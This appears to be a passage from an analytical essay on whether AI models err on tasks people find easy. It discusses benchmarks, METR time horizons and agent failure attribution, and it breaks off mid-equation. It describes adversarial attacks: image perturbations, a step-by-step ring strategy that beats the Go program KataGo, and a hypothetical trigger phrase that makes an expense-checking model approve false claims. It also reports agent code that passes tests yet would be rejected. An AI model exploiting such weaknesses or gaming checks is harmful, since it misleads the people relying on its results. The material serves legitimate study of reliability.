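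GPT-5 was also poor at judging which questions were hard for it. When Li and colleagues compared a question it got wrong with one it got right, GPT-5 had rated the one it missed as harder about 67% of the time. Guessing would give 50%.

A word game provides better evidence that models fail on things people find easy. In the *New York Times* Spelling Bee, players get seven letters and list as many words as they can, each with at least four letters and including one compulsory letter. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Tuck and Verma, 2025) compared models with 10,000 players on each of 58 puzzles.

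Words that were harder for people tended to be harder for models, but the correlation was only 0.28 to 0.42. The models rarely found some familiar words. About 91% of players found "data", for example, but the models found it in only 6% of attempts. Results were similar for "papa", "annotation" and "illicit".

The study combined 39 configurations, each a particular model with particular settings. Of these, 30 were fairly small Qwen3 models, and even the best of them found only 23% of all the words, compared with 68% for GPT-5-mini. The small models don't fully explain why the word "data" was missed 94% of the time. Even if all 30 had missed it every time, they would account for a miss rate of only 77%. To reach 94%, the nine configurations of GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 must also have missed it at least 73% of the time.

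Tuck and Verma hypothesise that models favour likely-looking letter patterns, as in the argument about likely text. They chose their most striking words because people usually found them and models usually did not, so those words show how large the gap can be but not how common it is. Players could also use hints, such as a list of how many words begin with each pair of letters, so the words look easier for people than they would be without help.

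These errors were omissions. None of the configurations used a forbidden letter in its final list, so someone who checks only the words on the list won't notice that a word such as "data" is missing.

### A strong model on puzzles nobody solved

The Dutch puzzles show how the pattern of errors changes as models become stronger. Each puzzle gives three clues to one word, such as a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a legal profession for *advocaat*. Nine native speakers supplied three answers for each of 200 puzzles, and 54% of their answers were right.

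GPT-5.6 Sol with maximum reasoning solved 88.8% of the puzzles, averaged over six orders of the clues. It solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles that all three people missed. Van Noord and Voors looked at these 43 puzzles but couldn't find a single reason for its success.

The model's errors suggest that human difficulty still affects its performance. We can use the published accuracies to calculate how many errors each model made on each group of puzzles.

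| Model | Average errors on 200 puzzles | Share on the 43 puzzles nobody solved | Share on the 57 puzzles all three people solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 121 | 28% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 | 82 | 36% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, no reasoning | 60 | 38% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, maximum reasoning | 42 | 38% | 9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 23 | 53% | 12% |

The best model did far better than people on the hardest puzzles, but just over half of its errors were on them. Its error rate was 27.5% on these puzzles, which no person solved, and 6.8% on the rest. The first rate is 4.0 times the second, and on this test the ratio has to exceed 3.7 for most errors to fall on the hardest puzzles. If just one of those errors had been on an easier puzzle instead, most of the errors would have been on the easier puzzles.

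As errors became rarer across models, a larger share of them were on the puzzles nobody solved. Reasoning halved Sol's errors on these puzzles but cut its errors on the others by about 70%. The share of errors on the easiest puzzles fell at first and then stayed around a tenth.

Only three people tried each puzzle, so the groups are imprecise. If half of all Dutch speakers can solve a puzzle, three chosen at random will all miss it one time in eight. Some of the puzzles nobody solved are therefore only moderately hard, which probably shrinks the measured difference between the groups.

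The researchers also classified the wrong answers from one run. Of Sol's 25 real errors, 7 were blanks and 13 were words that fitted two of the three clues. The best human solver made 78 errors, of which 47 were blanks. A reviewer can easily spot a blank, but she may accept a word that fits two clues unless she checks the third.

### Why the results differ

What makes a question hard depends on the task. Medical students have to memorise a huge number of facts, while a language model has read many of them in training, which would explain why models solved most of the hardest licensing questions. An ambiguous story gives both people and models too little information to answer. Rare words are also hard for both, since people and models did better on Dutch puzzles whose answers were common words. Finding words from a few letters seems to be hard for models whether or not the word is familiar.

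Arthur's correlation and the figures in Li and colleagues' table come from groups of models, so they reveal little about the few errors the best model still makes. Some studies report the strongest models separately. On the everyday scenarios, GPT-5.2's answers resembled people's less than weaker models' answers did, while on the Dutch puzzles Sol's errors were more concentrated on the hard cases. These findings are compatible, because a more accurate model makes fewer of the mistakes people make, so its answers can resemble theirs less whichever cases it still gets wrong.

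The people tested and their conditions also vary, so the same question could count as easy in one group and hard in another. Korean students have 100 minutes for 30 questions, so they miss some that they could solve with more time. A reviewer with no time limit might find those questions manageable. Spelling Bee players choose to play and can use hints, while Arthur paid people recruited online and asked them to answer as quickly as they could while staying accurate.

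These studies measure different things. The correlation on the medical exam is low mainly because models solved so many hard questions, which is no problem for someone checking their work. The Spelling Bee correlation includes words that models failed to list, and DRG describes improvement. Of these results, the shares from the Dutch puzzles come closest to showing where a strong model's remaining errors fall, but they are based on about 23 errors in one kind of puzzle.

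All these tests also contain few questions that practically everyone gets right, because test designers leave out questions that don't distinguish one student or model from another. The Korean data omit the two-point questions, and the Dutch benchmark excludes puzzles that one clue gave away. A model that failed on one easy case in a thousand would have about a 94% chance of getting through 57 such cases without an error. If an office gave it 10,000 such cases a month, it would make about ten errors.

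## Tests made from tasks people find easy

Some researchers have built tests entirely from tasks that people find easy. Such a test can show that a model fails at some of these tasks and, if researchers repeat it, whether later models still do. It cannot show what share of a model's errors are on tasks people find easy, because the test is designed to exclude tasks people find hard.

### Humanity's First Exam

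Google researchers released Humanity's First Exam, the source of the coffee mug question, in November 2026. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Kelly and colleagues began with popular social-media posts showing elementary mistakes by new models, then added examples from public lists of failures and from elementary reasoning exams. They sorted the resulting 500 trial prompts by the skill each one needed, then wrote new questions that models could not have seen in training.

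Each new question, called a seed, had to test a single skill, and at least one of five models had to get it wrong at least once in four attempts. The researchers also had to agree that the task and the mistake were easy to explain, that the task needed no expertise, and that it would look absurd for a leading model to fail. 321 seeds met these conditions.

The final exam uses 136 seeds, each with three variations, for a total of 544 prompts. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, says the variations change the wording, objects or layout but not the underlying logic. The researchers keep 432 of the prompts private so that developers can't train models on the answers.

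To meet the condition that a model must have failed, a question needed only one wrong answer out of 20 (five models with four attempts each). If every model got a question right 95% of the time, the question would still have a 64% chance of qualifying, and at 99% it would have an 18% chance. Some seeds may therefore be questions that models nearly always answer correctly.

Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters got each of the 136 seed questions right, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. If all four answered every seed, 50 seeds had one wrong answer each and the other 86 had none. Four raters are too few to show that nearly everyone would succeed. If only 70% of people can answer a question, there is still a 65% chance that at least three of four raters will get it right.

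The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8% of single attempts, so it was apparently more accurate than a typical rater. The comparison is rough because the model's figure includes the variations, while the raters' figure covers only the seeds. The raters may also have made careless mistakes. Still, the exam is evidence that leading models fail on some questions most people get right, but not that they fail on those questions more often than a person would.

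### Right once and right every time

Evaluators often give a model several attempts at a question. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, and pass^*k* is the chance that all of them are. If each attempt is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* = *p*^*k*.

Pass@*k* suits tasks where a wrong attempt does no harm, such as searching for a proof that a computer can check. Pass^*k* is more useful for work that a model repeats without supervision. The table shows how quickly the two diverge as *k* grows when attempts are independent.

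| Chance of success on one attempt | At least one of 4 right | All 4 right | All 16 right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% | 0.002% |
| 90% | 99.99% | 65.6% | 18.5% |
| 98% | Almost 100% | 92.2% | 72.4% |
| 99.9% | Almost 100% | 99.6% | 98.4% |

The last column matters because the exam's main score, family pass^4, credits a model for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts. Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. The top five were right on 96% to 98% of single attempts and scored 100% on the lenient family measure. On the stricter family pass^4, they averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. The gap between the lenient and strict scores was 7.6 percentage points for the most reliable model and 80.1 for the least reliable.

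With independent errors, a model that is right 97% of the time would pass only 61% of families. The top models did much better than that because their errors were bunched in a minority of families. (Whether a particular error comes back on every attempt needs a separate analysis.)

The strict score is easy to mistake for a per-answer success rate. Astra, the best model, failed at least once in nearly 8% of families (about ten), but only 2.2% of its answers were wrong. The introduction to Faisal's article says that even the best model fails nearly 8% of the time, without specifying that this is the share of families. A difference of a few points between two leading models also reflects only a handful of families.

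Faisal reports that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models for general use, passed 73.7% of families, well behind the top five. None of the models could search the web or run code, so a product that can run a program to count letters may do better on some of the text questions.

### Mostly mistakes of seeing

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. These included answers that misjudged a position, direction or path in a picture (31% of all wrong answers) and answers that miscounted objects (23%), according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. One public question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word, in order.

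Part of the reason is that 316 of the 544 prompts contain a picture. But that is only 58%, so a prompt with a picture produced, on average, at least twice as many wrong answers as one without. If the count covers all 18 models, the weaker ones made most of the errors, and the best model's few mistakes could be distributed differently.

Kelly and colleagues found that test-time reasoning helped far less with visual errors than with errors on text and symbols. A likely explanation is that the model reasons from what it has already extracted from the picture. If it has miscounted five mugs as four, reasoning in words won't necessarily correct the count.

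### From a failure rate to a share of errors

Suppose a model gets 2.2% of the exam's prompts wrong, and a company wants to know what share of the model's errors at work will be on cases people find easy. One in ten of the company's cases is hard, and the model gets 10% of those wrong.

If the model also gets 2.2% of the company's easy cases wrong, about 66% of its errors will be on easy cases. But the exam contains only questions that a model had already answered wrongly. If only one in fifty of the company's easy cases resembles those questions, and the model never fails on the others, it gets 0.044% of easy cases wrong, and they account for only about 4% of its errors.

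Both possibilities fit the exam result. To tell which is true, the company would need a sample of its own easy cases, chosen without regard to whether a model failed on them.

### Humanity's Sixth Sense

*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents a test, made by the companies Scale AI and Elorian, of things that a picture or short video implies but does not show directly. One question is whether a vehicle would fit between two parked cars, and another is why a person has stopped running after a bus.

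Annotators wrote 3,466 questions, and each had to pass three rounds of review. Reviewers rejected questions that needed expertise, questions on which people might reasonably disagree, and questions that a sharper close-up of the picture would settle at once. This left 522 questions, 288 with images and 234 with videos. Reviewers judged the questions by how people would respond to them, not by whether a model had failed on them, though the annotators presumably still had some idea of what models find difficult.

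Twenty people answered the questions and were right 93.1% of the time. The best model in the paper, GPT-6 Astra, scored 53.6%, and most of the 25 models scored below 40%. A newer ranking by Scale Labs puts Gemini 4 Argon slightly ahead at 55.4%, although the margin of error is about four points for each model.

This gap is much larger than the one on Humanity's First Exam, where the best models did better than the raters. Models have apparently become good at many elementary questions about what is in a picture but are still poor at working out what the picture implies. When Guo and colleagues removed the pictures and videos, Astra's score fell to 6.6%, so it was not simply guessing from the wording.

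They also sorted 8,573 failed attempts by cause. They attributed 53% to perception, such as misjudging a size or the direction someone is facing, and 41% to inferences about things out of view. Only 5% came from faulty reasoning about facts the model had got right. Models did worst on social questions, averaging 24.4% against 34.1% in the other areas.

Some questions look more debatable than these scores suggest. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives six examples on which three leading models were wrong on every attempt. In one, the models had to say from which side of the frame a traveller with two dogs had entered a painting. The official answer is the bottom edge, and the models said the lower-left side, which is close. In a clearer example, the models said a library shelf had too little space for two more white books, though there were gaps for them.

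Grading is also strict. An answer counts as correct only if another model, Claude Opus 5, decides that it satisfies every point listed for the question. But people answered under the same conditions, so strict grading alone is unlikely to explain a gap of nearly 40 points.

People were sure of their answer in three quarters of the cases where they were wrong, so checking only the answers they were unsure about would miss most of their mistakes. They said they were sure about 459 questions and got 94.1% right, and unsure about 63 and got 85.7% right. That is 27 mistakes when they were sure and 9 when they were not. The percentages also imply one human answer per question, which is enough to estimate people's average accuracy but not how hard any single question is.

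### Do the gaps close?

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, shows how quickly a gap between people and models can narrow. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover by trial what the controls do and how to win. The score depends partly on how many moves the player needs compared with people. At its release, people could solve all the games and leading models scored under 1%.

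By November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. It scored 100% with a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. Some of the apparent inability therefore came from how the evaluator connected the model to the games.

Scores have also risen on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, from 3% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 to 95.8% for Astra in November 2026. These puzzles were supposed to be easy for people, but Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all failed to solve a simple test* reports that more than 400 people took the test and averaged 60%. Saying that people can solve a puzzle often means only that some people did. A puzzle with a 60% average has a human difficulty of 40%, so an error on it hardly counts as an error on a case humans find easy.

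Guo and colleagues found that more reasoning and tool use helped models only modestly on Humanity's Sixth Sense. They conclude that the ability it tests does not emerge simply from extra computation while answering. But newer versions of the same models did considerably better.

| Models, oldest version first | Scores on Humanity's Sixth Sense |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.0%, 31.2%, 46.6% |
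| Claude Opus 4.8, 5, 5.5 | 23.5%, 30.5%, 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7, 3.8 Flash | 32.6%, 31.9%, 39.8%, 41.6% |

The margins of error are between three and four points, so the smallest changes mean little, but the gains of about 15 points are real improvements on this test. Nobody knows yet whether the gains will continue until the gap closes.

It is harder to tell whether models that stop making one set of errors on tasks people find easy then start making another. Each time models master an "easy" test, someone publishes a new one on which they do badly, but this could happen even if models acquired no new errors. Test designers look for tasks that models still fail, so a new test will start with low scores as long as any such tasks remain.

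If researchers build each year's test from easy tasks that current models fail, models will always do very badly on the newest test, even if they fail on far fewer kinds of task than before. For example, out of 10,000 kinds of easy task, models might fail on 1,000 one year, 100 the next and 10 the year after. Their scores on each new test would look the same as if they had failed on a different 1,000 kinds every year.

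In the silhouette experiment, a new version of Claude failed on pictures that were easier for people than the ones its predecessor had missed. This is some evidence that failures are shifting toward cases people find easy, though only a few pictures made the difference. The fast progress on ARC-AGI is evidence that the gap between models and people is closing, at least where developers know about a weakness and can practise on similar tasks. We cannot tell from either result how many unknown weaknesses remain.

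Researchers could measure how often models fail on easy tasks by drawing a random sample of such tasks without looking at any model's answers, keeping it private and running every new model on it. They could also record how long it takes to find a failure. Rojas describes a public contest, open until 15 December 2026, with $50,000 worth of merchandise for people who submit everyday questions that current models still get wrong. The winning questions will show some of the models' weaknesses. The number of unsuccessful submissions would be at least as informative, because needing 500 tries to find a failure suggests that failures are rarer than needing five does.

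### Searching with an algorithm

People who write trick questions search for failures by intuition. The adversarial images described earlier, some of which exploit non-robust features, come from a more efficient search. An algorithm tries tiny changes to a picture, builds on the ones that push the network towards a wrong answer, and stops when the network misclassifies the picture.

These errors look like the clearest examples of models failing on cases humans find easy, because the changed picture looks the same to a person as the original, though some experiments suggest that the changes can affect people to some degree.

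Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans Can Decipher Adversarial Images*, showed people several kinds of pictures that had fooled networks. Some were abstract patterns that a network had confidently labeled as objects. Participants had to guess the network's label for each picture. When they chose between that label and a random alternative, nearly all of them picked the network's label more often than chance.

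Zhou and Firestone had asked people to think like a machine, so their result shows that people can often see what might have misled the network, not that they would make the same mistake. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What Do Adversarial Images Tell Us About Human Vision?*, found that agreement between people and networks was much weaker and varied a great deal with the pictures and the labels people could choose from.

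For *Subtle Adversarial Image Manipulations Influence Both Human and Machine Perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) made two versions of an ordinary photograph, such as one of a vase of flowers. Using changes too small to notice, they altered one version so that a network would call it a cat and the other so that the network would call it a truck. Then they asked people which version looked more like a cat.

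Neither version looked like a cat, and the choice felt arbitrary. Still, people picked the "cat" version reliably more often than the 50% expected if they were insensitive to the changes, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The researchers attribute this to patterns in natural images that both people and networks are sensitive to.

The effect on people was small, however. It influenced which picture they chose when they had to pick between two that both plainly showed a vase, whereas the network changed its answer from a vase to a cat. A person asked to name the object will still get it right. These experiments weaken the claim that networks respond to something wholly foreign to human vision, but a network's error on such a picture is still an error on a case humans find easy, and usually an alien one as well.

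### Beating a superhuman Go program

The board game Go provides a test of whether such weaknesses disappear once a system is far better than people at its task. Two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of the opponent's stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, a freely available program, plays better than any human.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker learned by repeatedly playing a fixed version of KataGo, and eventually won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings.

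The attacker did not do this by playing well. Its main strategy has roughly these steps:

1. It lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's own stones form a ring.
2. It gradually surrounds the ring from outside.
3. KataGo fails to recognise that the ring is in danger and plays elsewhere.
4. The attacker fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures it, which usually decides the game.

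A reasonably experienced human player would see the threat in time. The strategy is also simple enough for people to learn. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur, studied it and then beat KataGo in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during the games. The strategy also worked on other strong Go programs, although the attacker had trained only against KataGo.

KataGo learned Go by playing an enormous number of games against itself. A player with its habits would rarely build such rings and then attack them this way, so its training did little to teach it to evaluate them. The positions are out-of-distribution for KataGo, but they follow the ordinary rules and are not especially hard for people.

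Could the developers simply add these positions to the training? Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried this and two other defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*

| Defence | Win rate of a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|
| Training KataGo on positions from the known attack | 91% |
| Many alternating rounds of training an attacker and a defender | 81% |
| Replacing the network with a vision transformer, a different design | 78% |

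Some of the defences worked against attacks the researchers already knew, but none worked against a new attacker trained against the improved program. Most of the successful new attacks were variations of the same ring strategy, so the defended programs had learned to handle particular rings without learning to judge rings in general.

This is one of the better-documented cases of a weakness that changed only slightly instead of disappearing. It is also discouraging, because Go has fixed rules, a clear winner and unlimited practice games, which should make a weakness easier to train away than in office work. The study is from 2024 and tested specialised programs, so its win rates can't be applied to current language models.

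### What a deliberate search implies about ordinary use

A system's ordinary error rate is the share of users' actual cases that it gets wrong. A deliberate search looks for any case the system gets wrong, whether or not a user would ever bring it. A system that fails on one case in ten billion has a very low error rate, but a good search may still find that case in an afternoon.

The Go attack doesn't make KataGo a weaker opponent for someone who plays normally. Counting such failures can't show what share of errors in ordinary work occur on tasks people find easy, because the researchers could have kept searching and found as many more failures as they wanted.

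The search does show that a long record of success on ordinary cases means only that errors are rare on cases of that kind. KataGo had an overwhelming record against people, but an amateur could still exploit a weakness in it.

A model's weakness on cases humans find easy matters much more once somebody gains from the errors. Suppose a company uses a model to check 10,000 expense claims a month, and the model wrongly approves 100 of them for ordinary reasons. The model also approves any claim containing a peculiar phrase that a human clerk might find absurd. Honest employees never write the phrase, so it causes no errors and no test on past claims will reveal it. If people learn about the phrase and use it in 50 false claims a month, it will account for a third of the model's errors.

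A search can also turn up a model's rare errors without an attacker. Suppose an engineer has a program generate 10,000 designs for a bracket and asks a model to pick the strongest. The model judges nearly all of them well but greatly overrates one in 5,000, perhaps because it overlooks that a part isn't attached. About two of the 10,000 designs will be overrated this way, so the model will probably pick a bad one despite an error rate of only 0.02% per design.

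## Long software and research tasks

Companies increasingly use models as agents, which work towards a goal over many steps, running programs and reading the results. In this section, human difficulty means the time a skilled person needs to complete a task. The best-known measurements come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

### The time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

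1. METR hires professionals with about five years' relevant experience and times them on each task. The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can grade the results.
2. It takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded. If no reliable time exists, it uses an estimate.
3. An agent attempts each task several times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail.
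4. METR fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time.

For a task that takes a person time *t*, the curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β).

When a task's length *t* equals *h*, the agent has a 50% chance of success, so *h* is called its 50% time horizon. β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The agent succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of length *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

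Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which makes β about 0.6. The tasks are too short to measure the stronger models released since then reliably. None of these tasks takes a person more than 30 hours, and METR considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable.

### How well human time predicts success

Agents fail more often on tasks that take people longer, but that time is a weak guide to whether an agent will pass a particular task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, meaning it was expected to pass about half of the tasks that take people that long. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of passing each of these tasks, it would have passed all six attempts or failed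 all six on only about 3% of them, so something other than length must decide most of these results.

There are also few tasks at each length, and *How to game the METR plot* objects to drawing large conclusions from so few. It points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours and none lasting two to four, while the fitted curve put the model's horizon at 59 minutes.

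Some of the unexplained variation comes from errors in the human times. METR (2026) estimated that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task recorded as two hours might really take 40 minutes. Such errors make human time look like a worse predictor than it is.

The times also leave out people who failed. If nine professionals give up on a task and the tenth finishes it in an hour, it counts as a one-hour task. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that accounting for failed human attempts raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47% but hardly changed how fast they double. The time a task takes and the share of people who fail it are therefore different measures of its difficulty.

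### Failures on short tasks

In a March analysis, METR noted that models occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy. To see how much this matters, METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the only change was to turn failures into passes.

This happens because a steep curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so even a few failures there fit it badly. Those failures make the whole fitted curve shallower, which raises the predictions for long tasks and can make a model look better at hard tasks.

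METR also tried a version of the curve that caps predicted success at 99.5%, inspired by research suggesting that people fail trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. This version predicted results on unseen tasks about as well as the original. People's lapses also matter when comparing models with people. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* uses METR's data to find the longest tasks on which a model is still more reliable than the people METR hired. On shorter tasks, the model still fails sometimes, but less often than those people do.

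Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI barely changed across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and the relationship was close to a straight line elsewhere. So knowing that one task takes a person 3 minutes and another takes 25 is almost no help in predicting which one an AI is more likely to fail.

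Short tasks can also account for most of a model's failures. METR's fitted curve gives Opus 4.6 a 9% failure rate on 15-minute tasks and 50% on 12-hour tasks. If it were given 90 of the short tasks and 10 of the long ones, the expected number of failures would be about eight on the short tasks and five on the long ones.

A 99% horizon would be the natural measure for a model that almost never fails short tasks. METR doesn't report one because measuring it would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. A failure caused by a faulty grading program on a two-minute task would look just like a failure on something people find easy.

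### More steps or harder steps

Agents would succeed less often on longer tasks even if the individual steps were no harder. In the earlier example, where an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, its chance of finishing without an error is about 90% for 10 steps, 50% for 69 steps and 37% for 100 steps.

People make the same kind of mistake. So, as with the copied figures, an error can count as human-hard or human-easy depending on whether the researcher scores the whole task or each step.

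If a model's error rate per step is constant and the number of steps is proportional to human time, its chance of success is 0.5^(*t* / *h*), where *t* is the time the task takes a human and *h* is the model's 50% horizon. The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon, but for Opus 4.6 it was about a tenth. The table compares this curve with Opus 4.6's, using its published horizons.

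| Time a person needs | Success with a constant error rate | Success on METR's fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 94% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 79% | 66% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 25% | 40% |

Opus 4.6 failed more short tasks than a constant error rate would produce, and its fitted curve falls more slowly at the long end. Errors in the human times flatten the curve, which explains part of the difference. METR's rough correction for these errors reduces the ratio between the two horizons from about 10 to about 6, compared with about 3 for a constant error rate. When METR counted the failures on short tasks as passes, the ratio was a little over 4. Accumulating slips could therefore explain much of the decline on long tasks, but not the failures on short ones.

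METR also fitted a Weibull survival curve, which engineers use to model how long a machine runs before it breaks. A constant error rate is a special case of this curve. The Weibull curve predicted unseen results about as well as the logistic curve, so it is hard to tell from the data which kind of process produces the failures.

Real runs are long enough for small error rates to matter. nilenso's *Reference Tables* cover 730 coding tasks attempted by two models from 2025. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a median of 78 steps and solved 44% of the tasks, while GPT-5 took 53 steps and solved 36%. If both had been right on 99% of steps, Sonnet 4.5 would have solved roughly 46% and GPT-5 roughly 59%. GPT-5 solved fewer tasks despite taking fewer steps, so the number of steps can't explain the difference. Agents can also repair mistakes, for example by correcting code after a failed test, so the relevant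 error rate counts only the mistakes they never repair.

The time people take on a task mixes length with intellectual difficulty in other ways too. METR doesn't count a job as a long task if people could simply divide it up. It treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and copying a thousand figures from one table to another wouldn't count as a long task either. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals a new problem. Eight hours of debugging may require a brilliant idea or only many ordinary ones.

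METR's professionals also start without background on the task, so they spend some time learning how things work. METR says models need to look up less. A task that takes people longer for this reason may not be harder for a model.

### Whether the type of work matters more

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents complete real tasks from the company's researchers without human help. In October 2026, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) adds that the figure for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Between 1 August and 18 October, agents succeeded unaided on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models and serve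 them to users.

Doubling the length of a task lowered the success rate by 11 percentage points, but the rate was 54 points lower for serving code than for monitoring. If each doubling cuts the odds of success by the same factor, serving code would have to take people about 40 times as long as monitoring for length alone to explain that gap.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the type of work predicts failure better than its duration. Monitoring and serving code are only two contrasting examples, and a fair test would compare different kinds of work of the same length. Researchers also choose what to delegate. If they hand over only the long tasks they expect an agent to manage, length will seem to matter less than it does. OpenAI similarly warns that the improvement since March could partly reflect changes in what researchers assigned.

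Human difficulty could also explain the difference between task types. Engineers may find writing serving code much harder than watching a training run, even when both take three hours. In that case, agents would be failing where people struggle, and duration would be a poor measure of difficulty.

Not every unsuccessful attempt is a wrong answer. The Rundown AI, describing OpenAI's previous report in September, notes that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a person to step in. So the 65% of such tasks that agents did not complete unaided in October may include many that they finished with help.

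Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's measurements in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks. METR found that models were still weaker at judgment than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Designing a good evaluation is also hard for people, so this result doesn't show that models fail at work humans find easy.

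Tasks that a program can grade are unusually tidy, and success on them carries over poorly to other work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared 80% horizons based on benchmarks with internal data from two companies. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He extrapolated these benchmark figures from a general index of model ability, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a gap this large would mean that an hour of human work on a benchmark is very different from an hour of work at a company.

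Automatic grading also misses errors. In March 2026, METR found that software maintainers would reject roughly half of recent agents' code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. A run counted as a success may therefore contain a mistake, and the curve of success rate against the time tasks take humans can't show whether a person would have easily avoided it.

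### Finding the step that went wrong

To find out whether a failed twelve-hour task went wrong at a hard step or an easy one, researchers have to locate the error that caused the failure, a process called failure attribution. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the mistake step as the earliest step whose error ultimately causes the failure. Later errors may just result from that one, as when an agent misreads a file name and then writes 50 lines of sound code for the wrong file.

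Who&When, a common test collection, contains 184 failed runs. According to *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026), the agents used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and each run is labeled with its decisive error. Automated methods are still poor at finding that error. On the harder, hand-crafted part of the collection, *FALAT* (2026) reports picking the right step 29.1% of the time, compared with 17.0% for an earlier method. These methods are applied to runs already known to have failed, but a person checking an agent's work usually doesn't know whether it failed.

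*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) describes the labels as costly and often ambiguous, because identifying the decisive step may require considerable expertise. This is some evidence that some of these errors are not obvious, even to someone looking for them.

Very few researchers, if any, have measured whether people would find the decisive step easy. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) may come closest. It instructs the AI model that looks for the error to favour the first step at which the agent had enough information to proceed correctly but failed to do so. This rules out some errors caused by missing information, but a step can be hard even when the agent has all the information it needs, as finding the best move in chess can be.

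*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reviews one study of 120 runs in which agents repeated the same action in a loop or failed to use a tool's output. Most people would probably avoid both mistakes. Another study, of about 10,000 runs, found that agents did worse with a badly specified plan than with no plan, and people also find it difficult to write a good plan for a long project. Neither finding shows how often the decisive error was one that people would easily avoid.

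Researchers could measure this directly by showing people what the agent had seen just before the decisive step in each failed run and asking them what to do next. The share who chose wrongly would indicate how hard that step is for humans. The researchers would also need to include steps that the agent got right, since people who know that an error is coming will look for a trap.

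## Whether errors repeat across runs and across models

If a model miscounts the mugs in a photograph, its user can ask it to count again, and a different total is a reason to check the photograph. If the model gives the same wrong total every time, asking again makes the error look more trustworthy. A second model doesn't help if it makes the same mistake. Users are therefore less likely to suspect an error that repeats, even one that people would find easy to avoid. On Humanity's First Exam, the best models' errors clustered in a minority of question families, which suggests that some errors do repeat.

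### Bias and variance

Statisticians split a model's error on a question into two parts. Bias is the error of its average answer, and variance is how far its individual answers scatter around that average.

Suppose a question has four options and the right answer is A. Write the right answer as the list (1, 0, 0, 0) and a run that answers B as (0, 1, 0, 0). The error of a run is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists, so it is 0 for a right answer and 2 for a wrong one. Over many runs,

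average error = bias² + variance,

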